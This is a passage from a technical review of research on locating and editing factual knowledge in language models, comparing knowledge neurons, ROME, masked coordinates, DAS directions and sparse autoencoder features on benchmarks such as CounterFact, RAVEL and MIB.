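When Dai and colleagues set a fact's neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31%. When they instead picked neurons by raw activation, both changes were below 2%. These are relative changes, so an answer with a probability of 60% would fall to about 43% and could easily remain the model's first choice.

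The researchers also tried to replace facts. A neuron writes to the residual stream through its column of the down-projection $W_F$, so they subtracted the old answer's embedding (the vector that represents that word) from the column and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the model's top choice for 34.4% of the facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons, and they reported little damage to other predictions. Even this edit works by writing along a direction in the residual stream, and the neurons determine when the model writes it.

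In the experiment closest to the Paris question, Dai and colleagues erased a whole relation and checked the effect on others. They set to zero the columns of the 20 neurons that appeared most often among the relation's facts. They measured the damage as perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts worse; a perplexity of 28 corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 28. Erasing work location raised perplexity by 141% on that relation and by 10% on the others. For country of citizenship, the figures were 37% and 4%. Erasing birthplaces or occupations more than doubled perplexity on that relation and raised it by only 1% or 4% on the others, but the starting values were already 1,450 and 2,279, so BERT could hardly predict those facts even before the erasure. Selective erasure is weaker evidence than a high Cause score would be, because an experimenter can damage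 an answer without being able to replace it with a chosen one.

### 2022: ROME edits along a direction

A year later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an edit that doesn't pick out neurons. They first used causal tracing to look for where a model recalls a fact. This technique, which Choe and colleagues later applied to Qwen models, adds noise and then restores components. In GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters), the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer-15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs up to 1.6.

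Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats $W_F$ in one middle layer as a memory that maps keys to values. The key $\mathbf{k}_*$ is the whole vector of MLP neuron activations at the subject's last token, averaged over 50 random openings of the text. The value $\mathbf{v}_*$ is an MLP output that makes the model give the new answer, and an optimizer searches for it. ROME then changes the weights to

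$$\hat{W} = W_F + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{\mathbf{v}_* - W_F\mathbf{k}_*}{(C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*)^{\top}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

where $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, records which neurons tend to be active together. The added matrix is one column times one row, which is what "rank one" means. Multiplying the new weights by any activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ shows what the edit does:

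$$\hat{W}\mathbf{h} = W_F\mathbf{h} + c(\mathbf{h})\,(\mathbf{v}_* - W_F\mathbf{k}_*), \qquad c(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{h}}{\mathbf{k}_*^{\top}C^{-1}\mathbf{k}_*}$$

At the key, $c = 1$ and the block outputs $\mathbf{v}_*$. For a subject whose activations give $c$ near 0, the block's output barely changes. ROME's edit therefore reads along one direction in the space of MLP neurons and writes along one direction in the residual stream.

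The factor $c(\mathbf{h})$ depends on the subject but not on the question, because the activations at "Paris" can't depend on later words. The edited block therefore adds the same vector there whether the prompt goes on to ask about the country or the language. Whether the model still answers "French" when asked about the language depends on $\mathbf{v}_*$. While searching for $\mathbf{v}_*$, Meng and colleagues penalize changes to what the model predicts after "Paris is a". This protects the general idea of what Paris is, but nothing in the procedure specifically protects its language or time zone.

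Researchers compared ROME with knowledge-neuron editing on CounterFact, a benchmark they built from false statements such as "The Space Needle is in Paris". The scores below are percentages over 7,500 test cases in GPT-2 XL.

| Edit | New answer more likely than old | Same, on paraphrases | Neighboring subjects keep the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
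| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Editing knowledge neurons worked barely better than making no edit. Some of the gap between this method and ROME may not come from the difference between neurons and directions, because ROME also optimizes the vector it writes for each fact, while the knowledge-neuron method adds a fixed multiple of a word's embedding. The last column covers only subjects like Marseille, so it doesn't measure whether ROME can change one fact about Paris without changing the others.

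ROME edits one fact at a time. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes ROME's successor, MEMIT, which inserts thousands of facts in one pass but has no term that explicitly protects the model's existing knowledge. A rank-one edit leaves a trace in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

### 2023: tracing doesn't predict where an edit will work

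Meng and colleagues reported that ROME's edits generalized best, on average, at the same token and in the same middle layers that causal tracing had highlighted, which seemed to confirm that tracing had located the facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this match also holds for individual facts.

Researchers measured the tracing effect of 652 facts that GPT-J knew at nine of the model's layers. They then edited each fact with ROME at those layers and recorded how far the probability of the new answer rose, as a share of the largest possible rise. If tracing shows where to edit, the edits should work better where the tracing effect is larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success,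 and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% figure is less impressive than it sounds. ROME averaged above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so "layer" may mostly distinguish the last layer from the rest, and success varied little within a layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. But the near-uniform success is also a problem for the original inference, because edits worked at layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact. Hase and colleagues report the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also made the editing task more like tracing by adding noise to the subject and requiring the edit to restore the correct answer. Tracing effects then did relate to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

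Tracing measures whether a vector holds enough information to restore the old answer. An edit has to write something that overrides whatever the rest of the model contributes, and it can do this at a place that never held the old fact. Tracing therefore doesn't establish where an edit will work. Dai and colleagues cited successful edits as support for having located a fact, but an edit could have worked equally well elsewhere.

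A good patching score therefore only makes a neuron or dictionary feature a candidate for editing. An interchange intervention is closer to an edit than causal tracing is, because it writes a new answer instead of restoring the old one, but a weight edit also has to work on every later prompt. The only reliable test is to make the edit and try it on new phrasings and on the subject's other attributes. This conclusion is an extrapolation, because Hase and colleagues compared layers rather than kinds of unit.

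### 2024: words, facts and phrasings

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied Dai and colleagues' search to grammar instead of facts. The researchers gave BERT sentences in which "this", "that", "these" or "those" has to agree with a noun. The search found the same neuron for every pairing of "these" or "those" with a noun, and a second neuron for most pairings with "this" or "that". By the method's own measures, grammatical number is about as localized as a fact.

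Zeroing the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely. It also made "scattered" less likely, which can come before a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often comes before a plural one. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons store patterns of word use and that these patterns don't amount to knowledge. Dai and colleagues had some evidence against this reading. The neurons for Ireland's capital were much more active on "Dublin is the capital and largest city of Ireland" than on a sentence that only mentioned Dublin and Ireland. However, the first sentence also contains the word "capital", so a neuron that responds to words would behave the same way.

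A neuron that tracks words could still separate two facts if editing it changed only one of the answers. A bigger problem for neuron editing is that the edits often failed to change any answer. After Niu and colleagues edited the grammar neurons, BERT switched to the ungrammatical option in at most 5.2% of cases. They also cite an evaluation by Yao and colleagues in which editing knowledge neurons successfully changed facts 1.7% to 47.9% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

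ROME changed the model's answers, but only narrowly. After Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to make Rome the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After they edited it to say that a lawyer, not a dentist, treats a toothache, it still said that a dentist treats "tooth pain". Meng and colleagues had already acknowledged the first problem. The model stores an association separately in each direction, so changing the reversed sentence takes a second edit. The second problem fits how ROME works, since "tooth pain" may produce a different activation pattern that doesn't match the key. These failures show that the edit covers less than a person would mean by "the fact", but they don't show that the edited layer plays no part in recall.

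The other objection of that year concerned the paraphrase filter. Keeping the neurons that most paraphrases have in common makes sense only if such neurons exist. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, therefore found the neurons for each phrasing separately and measured how well the sets agreed. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set for phrasing $i$, their consistency score is

$$CS = \frac{\text{number of neurons that appear in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i}{\text{number of neurons that appear in any } \mathcal{N}_i}$$

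A fact counted as inconsistent if its score fell below a fixed threshold. In GPT-2, 42% of facts were inconsistent under all three search methods, compared with 55% in Llama2-7B and 77% in Llama3-8B. Even the "consistent" facts had average scores of only 0.16 to 0.25. All three methods are variants of integrated gradients and may share its weaknesses, such as giving low scores to redundant neurons, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

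Editing gave a more direct test. Chen and colleagues tried to erase the inconsistent facts in Llama3-8B by zeroing the weights of different sets of neurons (higher is better in the first three columns):

| Neurons erased | Success on the edited phrasing | Success on other phrasings | Unrelated answers kept | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those for one phrasing | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
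| Those for any phrasing | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |
| Those that score highly and steadily | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.88 | 9% |

When researchers erased the neurons for one phrasing of a fact, the model could still recall the fact from other phrasings. Erasing the neurons for all the phrasings affected recall from the others too, but it also damaged unrelated answers and the model's general ability to predict text.

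The last row gives Chen and colleagues' own reply to the objection. They choose neurons by their average score across phrasings minus a penalty for how much the score varies, which recovers most of the generalization while losing little else. In their account, neurons are tied more to queries than to facts, and attention selects which ones to use. When they weakened the strongest attention links for a query, that query's neurons became less active while the neurons for other phrasings hardly changed. They also argue that neurons are the most natural unit to study and the easiest to verify. Their improved method still succeeds only about a third of the time on the phrasing it edits.

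### 2025 and 2026: small sets of neurons again

Recent work still looks for small sets of neurons, but often for something other than a single fact. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) keeps the entity in the prompt fixed and varies the attribute, so it finds neurons for an entity, whereas Dai and colleagues looked for neurons for a fact. In many cases, intervening on very few neurons was enough to make the model answer as if the prompt were about that entity. This shows that neurons can be used to control a model, but it is also some evidence against separability, because a neuron that gives access to everything about Paris would change the country and the language together.

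The problem of phrasings has reappeared in models that process images as well as text. *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split* (2026) reports that these models can store knowledge of an entity in separate pathways for text and images, so an edit can fail when the query is only text or only an image. *SCAN* (2026) does better, with near-perfect scores after 1,000 sequential edits. It selects nodes of an attribution graph, a map of influences that researchers often build from learned features, so it may not be evidence about MLP neurons, even though its title includes the word "neuron".

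An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, written up in a forum post, comes closer to the Paris question. The prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" leads the model to "Austin", and the same prompt with San Francisco leads to "Sacramento". The author ranked MLP neurons by

$$\delta_j \times \frac{\partial}{\partial h_j}\big(\text{logit}(\text{Sacramento}) - \text{logit}(\text{Austin})\big)$$

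where $\delta_j$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two prompts and a logit is the model's raw score for a token. A high rank requires that the neuron differ between the prompts and that changing it affect the answer. Copying the activation differences of top-ranked neurons into the Dallas prompt, at its last token, made "Sacramento" beat "Austin" in 9 of 12 runs, sometimes with as few as five neurons from the later layers. Random neurons had almost no effect, and reversing the sign of the differences reversed the effect.

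The experiment took about 20 hours. The post describes its most striking result inconsistently: in the summary, a single neuron causes the shift, but in the detailed account, the shift comes from patching several neurons at more than one token. A reader also objected that ranking neurons by gradient would find influential ones even if individual neurons had no meaning. The result is also limited as evidence of separability, because the author chose the neurons for one pair of cities, while the definition requires a set that works for every pair. In addition, the patch acts just before the model produces its answer, where it may simply promote the word "Sacramento". The post doesn't report whether the model's other beliefs about Dallas stayed the same.

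Ranking neurons one at a time also misses interactions between them, as Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) found with a similar formula in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*. They changed "neurons", which in their paper are entries of the attention heads' outputs, to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital, without examples in the prompt. Changing between 1 and 64 entries was usually enough. But some of the 16 entries with the highest predicted benefit for translation lowered the score of the correct word, and the best strength for one entry depended on how strongly they changed another. Ernst and colleagues therefore adjust the whole set together. A binary mask trained over all units at once can also account for such interactions, unlike the forum experiment's ranking or the original search for knowledge neurons.

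## Which separates facts better when both are patched in the same way?

Neuron editing and ROME choose where to edit in different ways and write different things there, so their success rates can't show how much the choice of unit matters. A cleaner test keeps the prompts, layer, token and copying operation fixed and varies only whether the experimenter copies coordinates, dictionary features or trained directions. Researchers have run versions of this test on facts about cities in Llama2-7B, GPT-2 small, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. In all of these experiments, a "neuron" is a coordinate of the residual stream, not an MLP neuron like those Dai and colleagues edited.

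### How to choose what to copy

There are $2^{4096}$ ways to choose a subset of Llama2-7B's 4,096 coordinates, so nobody can try them all. *Differential binary masking* turns the choice into something that gradient descent can learn. Each coordinate $i$ gets a number $\theta_i$, which determines what share $g_i$ of its value comes from the source prompt:

$$g_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_i/T}}, \qquad \tilde{x}_i = (1-g_i)\,x_{b,i} + g_i\,x_{s,i}$$

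The temperature $T$ controls how close the shares are to 0 or 1. If $\theta_i = 0.5$, the share is 0.62 at $T = 1$ and 0.993 at $T = 0.1$. If $\theta_i = -0.5$, it is 0.38 and 0.007 at the same two temperatures. Training starts at a higher temperature, where the share changes gradually with $\theta_i$, and ends at a low one, where nearly every share is 0 or 1, which gives the binary mask.

The training signal comes from counterfactual answers. When the base prompt asks for the country of Paris and the source prompt mentions Tokyo, the desired answer is "Japan", and training minimizes

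$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = -\log P(A_{E'}) + \lambda \sum_i |\theta_i|$$

where $P(A_{E'})$ is the patched model's probability of the source's value. The second term is meant to keep the number of copied coordinates small. Nothing in this loss rewards the mask for preserving the language of Paris. Huang and colleagues therefore added a multi-task version, which also asks the patched model about every other attribute $B$ and rewards the original answers:

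$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{multi}} = -\log P(A_{E'}) - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \log P(B_E)$$

They found that this version generally works better without the sparsity penalty, because copying too much already damages the other answers.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) uses the same counterfactual answers but learns the directions themselves. It patches the part of the vector that lies along $k$ perpendicular directions, and gradient descent rotates those directions until the patched model gives the desired answers. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 directions, and more directions usually worked better. Multi-task DAS adds the same reward for preserving other attributes.

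A coordinate mask is a special case of DAS in which each direction lies along a single coordinate axis. With enough directions and perfect training, DAS should therefore fit its training examples at least as well as any mask, so a higher score for DAS is no surprise. The open questions are how large the advantage is and whether it carries over to new cities and phrasings. It did not carry over for Nobel laureates, where single-task DAS scored 46.5 on prompt templates held out from training and the single-task coordinate mask scored 56.0.

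For dictionary features, Huang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier, or probe, to predict a city's country from its feature activations, with an L1 penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights to zero. They then copied the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. Training the probe shows which features carry information about the country, but it doesn't involve running a patched model.

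### Llama2-7B: a small lead for coordinates

These are the average Disentangle scores over the five entity types in RAVEL. The Entity column is for scores on new entities, and the Context column is for scores on new prompt templates.

| What the patch copies | Training signal for the choice | Entity | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | None | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | Attribute labels | 48.6 | 46.8 |
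| Directions from an adversarial probe | Attribute labels | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coordinates, mask | Counterfactual answers | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Coordinates, multi-task mask | Counterfactual answers | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| Directions, DAS | Counterfactual answers | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Directions, multi-task DAS | Counterfactual answers | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The coordinate mask beat the SAE features by 3.6 points on new entities and by 3.0 on new templates. But only the mask was trained on the effects of patching. A probe chose the SAE features, and a feature that predicts the country doesn't necessarily control the model's answer, so the probe could easily have picked the wrong features from a good dictionary.

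The adversarial probe helps show how much the training signal matters. It searches for directions whose removal leaves a linear classifier unable to predict the attribute. These directions can point anywhere, as in DAS, but they are chosen using attribute labels, as the SAE features are. On new entities, they scored almost the same as the SAE features and 7.7 points below DAS. Much of the difference between rows may therefore reflect how researchers chose the units. The study did not test a probe-selected set of coordinates, which would have been the matching comparison for the SAE features.

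The SAE was also at a disadvantage because the experimenters put its decoded vector back into the model, which discards the reconstruction error, whereas the coordinate and DAS patches lose nothing.

The SAE features scored about the same as the estimated score for an unpatched model, and the plain coordinate mask scored only 2 to 5 points more. This estimate extends the earlier calculation from cities to all five entity types. An unpatched model would score 47.7 on average if source and base always differed on the target, and the published results suggest that they nearly always do. For the size of physical objects, which has only four possible values, two of the patches had Cause scores of 2 and 3. Pairs that shared a size would have counted as successes even without a patch, so such pairs must have been rare.

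The scores for individual attributes, in the appendix of the paper, show how each method earned its average. For the two attributes in the Paris question, on new cities, they were:

| What the patch copies | Country: Cause / Isolation | Country: Disentangle | Language: Cause / Isolation | Language: Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 70.0 / 40.4 | 55.2 | 5.0 / 91.8 | 48.4 |
| Coordinates, mask | 70.6 / 44.8 | 57.7 | 54.3 / 42.9 | 48.6 |
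| Coordinates, multi-task mask | 73.0 / 58.6 | 65.8 | 52.3 / 56.7 | 54.5 |
| DAS | 83.8 / 30.1 | 57.0 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 55.2 |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6 / 82.7 | 74.2 | 51.7 / 86.4 | 69.1 |

Patching either the SAE features or the masked coordinates changed the country about 70% of the time and disturbed more than half of the other answers. Neither patch separated language from the other attributes. Their averages for language were nearly equal, but the SAE patch rarely changed the language, while the coordinate patch changed it about half the time and damaged most of the other attributes.

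The table also shows that the training objective can matter more than the unit. When trained only to change the country, DAS did no better than the coordinate mask: it changed the country more often but preserved less. Adding the reward for preservation raised the coordinate mask's score by 8 points and DAS's by 17. With that reward, directions beat coordinates by 8 points for country and 15 for language. These are the study's fairest comparisons between a trained direction and a coordinate. Multi-task DAS scored high while patching a subspace with only about 4% of the full vector's dimensions.

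The SAE beat the coordinate mask on latitude and longitude for new cities, by 2 and 6 points, and on verbs in both settings (48.1 to 43.4 for new verbs, 44.8 to 42.0 for new templates). It scored higher on verbs because it left their definitions and pronunciations almost unchanged. The SAE patch had a Cause score of 3.5 and an Isolation score of 93.4 for definitions, and 3.0 and 85.4 for pronunciations. The coordinate mask changed about half of the definitions and pronunciations but disrupted most other answers. On the past tense and the singular form, where both patches changed most answers, the coordinate mask was slightly ahead.

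Verbs may be a poor test of separation. Every verb in the benchmark has its own past tense, singular form and pronunciation, so copying any of these comes close to copying the word's identity. Even multi-task DAS averaged a Cause score of only 8.8 on new verbs.

Coordinates can also score higher without separating the facts. They led by 9.6 points on Nobel laureates in the Entity setting, and about a third of that lead came from award year and birth year, which both patches changed less than 1% of the time. The coordinate patch scored higher on these years because it preserved 92% and 99% of the other answers, while the SAE patch preserved about 80%, perhaps because decoding had already damaged the vector. On the laureate's field and gender, coordinates led by about 15 points each and transferred the new value more than half the time, so the lead there reflects some separation.

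### GPT-2 small: the same mask for every unit

Chaudhary and Geiger removed the difference in supervision by training the same kind of mask, on the same counterfactual answers, over residual coordinates and over the features of four publicly available SAEs. The training data covered both questions, so every mask learned to change one answer and preserve the other. They also trained DAS, which learns the directions and the mask together, to estimate what is achievable.

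The four SAEs differ in their training. Joseph Bloom's has the standard design, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty. OpenAI's is a top-k SAE. Apollo Research trained one of its two to preserve the model's output distribution, and the other to preserve the activations of later layers as well. Each target attribute had 1,600 interventions, and the experimenters held out 20% of them for the final test. The table below shows the results when the target was the country. Each cell gives the Disentangle score, with the share of countries changed and the share of continents preserved in parentheses. "Knowledge kept" is the model's accuracy on the country test when an SAE's reconstruction replaces the original vector and nothing else changes.

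| What the patch copies | Layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 71 (96 / 46) | 100 | 73 (97 / 49) | 100 |
| OpenAI SAE features | 73 (95 / 51) | 95 | 70 (88 / 53) | 88 |
| Bloom SAE features | 43 (49 / 36) | 56 | 64 (79 / 48) | 77 |
| Apollo SAE features, output only | 54 (84 / 24) | 67 | 44 (66 / 22) | 84 |
| Apollo SAE features, output and later layers | 59 (86 / 33) | 1 | 44 (66 / 22) | 83 |
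| DAS directions | 94 (94 / 93) | 100 | 94 (98 / 91) | 100 |

With the same mask, the OpenAI SAE roughly matched coordinates, scoring two points higher at layer 1 and three points lower at layer 5. The other three SAEs scored much lower. Each test set had about 320 pairs, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of almost 3 points, and differences as small as the OpenAI SAE's are weak evidence about which unit is better.

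Some of the shortfall comes from reconstruction error rather than poor separation. At layer 1, the Bloom SAE's reconstruction alone cut the model's knowledge of the cities to 56%, and its patch then produced the right country 49% of the time. No choice of features could have done much better, because the model could no longer recognize about half the cities from the reconstructed vector. The OpenAI SAE at layer 5 shows the same pattern with less loss. Its reconstruction left the model's knowledge at 88%, and its patch produced the right country 88% of the time.

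The layer-1 figures for the second Apollo SAE are hard to reconcile. Its reconstruction leaves the model with 1% of its knowledge, yet a patch that decodes features from the same SAE produces the right country 86% of the time. Chaudhary and Geiger don't explain the discrepancy, so that row deserves less weight than the others.

The larger doubt is that the coordinate scores for country (71) and continent (72) are close to two measurements of one solution, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Suppose we copy a set $S$ of coordinates from Tokyo into Paris to change the country. The patched vector has $S$ from Tokyo and everything else from Paris. We get the same vector if we start with Tokyo and copy everything except $S$ from Paris to change the continent. The desired answers are also the same, Japan and Europe, so the complement of a good country mask is a good continent mask.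 This is why the shares copied by the layer-1 masks, which as noted earlier are close to everything for the country (89%) and close to nothing for the continent (12%), add up to roughly 100%.

By this symmetry, copying everything to change the country is equivalent to copying nothing to change the continent, so copying everything is the trivial baseline for the country score. Chaudhary and Geiger instead plot empty interventions, against which a score of 71 for the country looks like substantial separation.

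The country mask at layer 1 preserved the continent on 46% of the pairs. If about that many pairs share a continent, the mask did not separate country from continent. The share would be 46% if, for example, 60% of the 40 cities were on one continent, 30% on a second and 10% on a third, since $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. If the cities were spread more evenly, fewer pairs would share a continent, and the mask would have partly separated the two facts.

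The published numbers aren't enough to settle this, but the layer-5 masks fit the trivial strategy just as well. They copied 88% and 12% of the coordinates, with accuracies near 100% on countries and near 50% on continents. This is an inference, though, and Chaudhary and Geiger treat the coordinate score as a meaningful baseline that SAEs should exceed. If the inference is right, the best SAE only matched a unit that also mostly failed to separate the facts.

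The OpenAI SAE's masks were less lopsided. Only about 2% of its features were active on a given city at layer 1. The country mask copied about 70% of those, and the continent mask about 30%. Yet the SAE preserved the continent only 5 points more often than the coordinates did, so the features it did not copy evidently carried little of the information the model needs to name the continent.

The DAS score of 94 can't come from a trivial strategy, because DAS preserves the continent on over 90% of the pairs. However, the researchers divided pairs of cities, not cities, between training and test, so the same 40 cities appear in both. With 768 coordinates and only 40 cities, DAS could learn where each of these cities lies. The result therefore shows that directions can separate the two facts for these 40 cities, but not that the same directions would work for a city absent from training. RAVEL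 runs that harder test on Llama2-7B in its Entity setting.

### Larger models: keeping the reconstruction error

A comparison in *MIB*, an interpretability benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), addresses the problem of lost knowledge by adding the base prompt's reconstruction error back after every SAE patch. Mueller also led the steering study *From Isolation to Entanglement*, which is a separate experiment. For *MIB*, the researchers trained the same kind of mask over coordinates, principal components and SAE features. The SAEs came from large public collections, Gemma Scope for Gemma-2 2B and Llama Scope for Llama-3.1 8B. DAS again learned its directions from counterfactual answers.

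The benchmark's headline finding is that SAE features are no better than coordinates, but only one of the five tasks behind it directly tests facts about an entity. That task uses RAVEL's cities and three of their attributes: country, continent and language. The others test different variables:

- In a multiple-choice task about the colors of objects, the prompt states the fact, and the variables are the position of the right answer and its letter.
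- A set of grade-school science questions does require knowledge, but the variables are again the position and the letter, not the scientific fact.
- An addition task looks for the digit that the model carries from the ones to the tens.
- A task about names looks for the identity and position of the person who gives something away. It patches the outputs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and has no SAE results.

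On the city task, the score is the percentage of desired answers over an even mix of questions about the target attribute and about the others. For each layer, the researchers tried the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt, and kept the better one. These are the scores at the best layer:

| What the patch copies | Gemma: continent | Gemma: country | Gemma: language | Llama: continent | Llama: country | Llama: language |
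|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| SAE features | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Coordinates | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS directions | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |

SAE features were one point ahead of coordinates on continent and language in Gemma, and 2 to 9 points behind on everything else. For country in Gemma and language in Llama, SAE features did no better than copying the whole vector. Coordinates beat the whole vector in all six columns, though sometimes only slightly. Every row's scores are inflated because they come from the best of many layers, and the averages over layers are lower. Muratore and Mathis found that in Gemma these averages are close to the score of a random subspace.

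DAS beat coordinates in every column, by between 2 points (country in Gemma) and 14 points (continent in Gemma). In GPT-2 small, the gap was over 20 points for both targets. This difference may be partly because the MIB task has many more cities and Mueller and colleagues gave DAS an eighth of the residual stream's dimensions. In GPT-2 small, DAS copied about three quarters of the dimensions to change the country at layer 1.

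The remaining tasks gave similar results. SAE features and coordinates can be compared on 16 combinations of variable and model, 6 of them factual. Averaged over layers, coordinates scored higher in all 16. At the best layer, coordinates scored higher in 13, and SAE features scored one point higher in the other three. These comparisons share models and SAEs, so they aren't independent, but they make it unlikely that the result is peculiar to city facts.

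Adding the error back can put SAE features at a disadvantage, because the SAE patch can't change any part of "France" that sits in the error, while a patch on coordinates can replace all of it. The MIB result therefore shows that discarding the error isn't the only reason SAE features did poorly, but the comparison still isn't completely fair to them.

The training procedure may also favor coordinates. Every coordinate has a value for every city, so each training example gives some evidence about whether to copy it. A dictionary feature for one country matters only when the base or source city is in that country. Mueller and colleagues trained the city masks for a single pass over about 30,000 examples and say they didn't search exhaustively for the best settings. A longer search might raise the SAE scores, but it might raise the others too.

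### Better dictionaries

If the dictionary is the problem, newer SAEs might do better. Karvonen and colleagues trained seven types of SAE in three sizes, with about 20 to 640 features active per token, on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. Their SAEBench version of RAVEL trains a mask over the features, as the two studies above did.

They report that RAVEL scores generally rise as more features are active at once. This counts against the idea that sparsity itself separates facts, but an SAE with more active features also tends to reconstruct its input better, and either change could be responsible. Among the largest dictionaries, with about 65,000 features and 40 to 200 active at a time, Matryoshka SAEs scored best. They are trained so that smaller, nested parts of the dictionary have to reconstruct the input on their own, which encourages them to keep general features such as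 "Asia" alongside specific ones such as "India". They also had the least feature absorption, the fault described earlier using India and Asia.

As a check, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a model with random weights, and these generally scored much lower than SAEs on the trained model. The RAVEL scores therefore seem to reflect something the model learned, though Karvonen and colleagues caution against comparing scores across models. They ranked SAEs against one another, so the success of the Matryoshka design doesn't show that it beats coordinates. The MIB comparison doesn't show this either, because it used other SAEs.

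A study from July 2026 reuses the SAEBench procedure and reveals how many features a mask selects. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, trained masks to change the country of a city in Gemma-2-2B, using three of the SAEs with about 65,000 features:

| SAE type | Features selected for country | Of these, active in at least eight contexts |
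|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 |
| Top-k | 2,828 | 1,167 |
| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 |

All three sets of selected features are larger than the model's residual stream, which has 2,304 coordinates. Only a few of these features are active on any one city, so a patch changes far fewer values than there are features in the set. Still, there is no single "country" feature to copy. Between 40% and 59% of the selected features were active in fewer than eight contexts, so the training examples could have given little guidance on whether to copy them. This fits the concern that masks over large dictionaries are hard to train.

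Hoang and colleagues then removed individual features and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Few features had the same effect across contexts. The effects of features selected for country were more orderly than those of features involved in tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, but they still usually varied along several directions. The study doesn't compare these features with coordinates, so it doesn't show which separates facts better. But its results make it harder to treat a dictionary feature as a fixed control for one fact, since even a feature that the mask selected for country can push the model's answers in different directions for different prompts.

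## Do dictionary features erase facts more cleanly than neurons?

Dictionary features had no clear lead in the patching experiments, but those experiments used residual coordinates as "neurons" and tested replacing one fact with another. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared dictionary features with MLP neurons and tried to remove facts instead. They had found a year earlier that a fact's neurons change with its phrasing, and they concluded that features are the better unit. Removing one feature had about three times the effect of removing one neuron, and a feature-based editing method erased private facts more reliably and with less damage.

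An erasure is clean if it removes the target fact and leaves the rest intact. To show this, an experiment must measure both effects, just as patching needs both Cause and Isolation. Some experiments in this area measure only the removal.

### Removing units from a running model

Chen and colleagues worked with Gemma-2 2B and 9B. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) had released SAEs for every layer of both models in *Gemma Scope*. These SAEs use the JumpReLU function, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The facts came from ParaRel, a collection of sentences to complete, with several phrasings for most relations. Examples are "The official language of Republic of Ingushetia is" (Russian) and "Somalia is located in" (Africa).

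For each fact, the researchers selected the features whose activation exceeded 30% of the largest feature activation in any layer. They scored neurons with a variant of the integrated gradients method that Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons, and selected those above a threshold. A fact typically had more selected neurons than features, sometimes 20 or more neurons.

They then set the selected units to zero and measured what share of the correct answer's probability disappeared:

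$$\Delta\text{Prob} = \frac{P_{\text{before}} - P_{\text{after}}}{P_{\text{before}}}$$

Removing the selected features from the residual stream after the MLP block gave a $\Delta$Prob of about 0.85. This was roughly 1.9 times the figure for neurons, which implies about 0.45 for neurons. Removing only the strongest feature gave about 0.6, while removing only the strongest neuron gave about 0.2.

A residual feature has an advantage because several layers can contribute to it. But Chen and colleagues also removed features from the MLP activations, the vector whose entries are the MLP neurons. Removing these features gave a $\Delta$Prob of nearly 0.8, so the difference in location explains only a small part of the features' lead over neurons.

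The size of the change may explain more. Suppose an activation vector has squared length $L^2$. Each of the 9,216 neurons in one layer of Gemma-2 2B contributes $L^2/9216$ on average. If an SAE describes the same vector with about 100 active features at right angles to each other, each contributes $L^2/100$ on average, some 90 times as much. Neuron activations are uneven, so the gap between the strongest feature and the strongest neuron is probably much smaller. Still, removing one feature and removing one neuron change the vector by different amounts, and Chen and colleagues did not match them. A fairer comparison would remove enough neurons to change the vector by the same distance as removing the feature.

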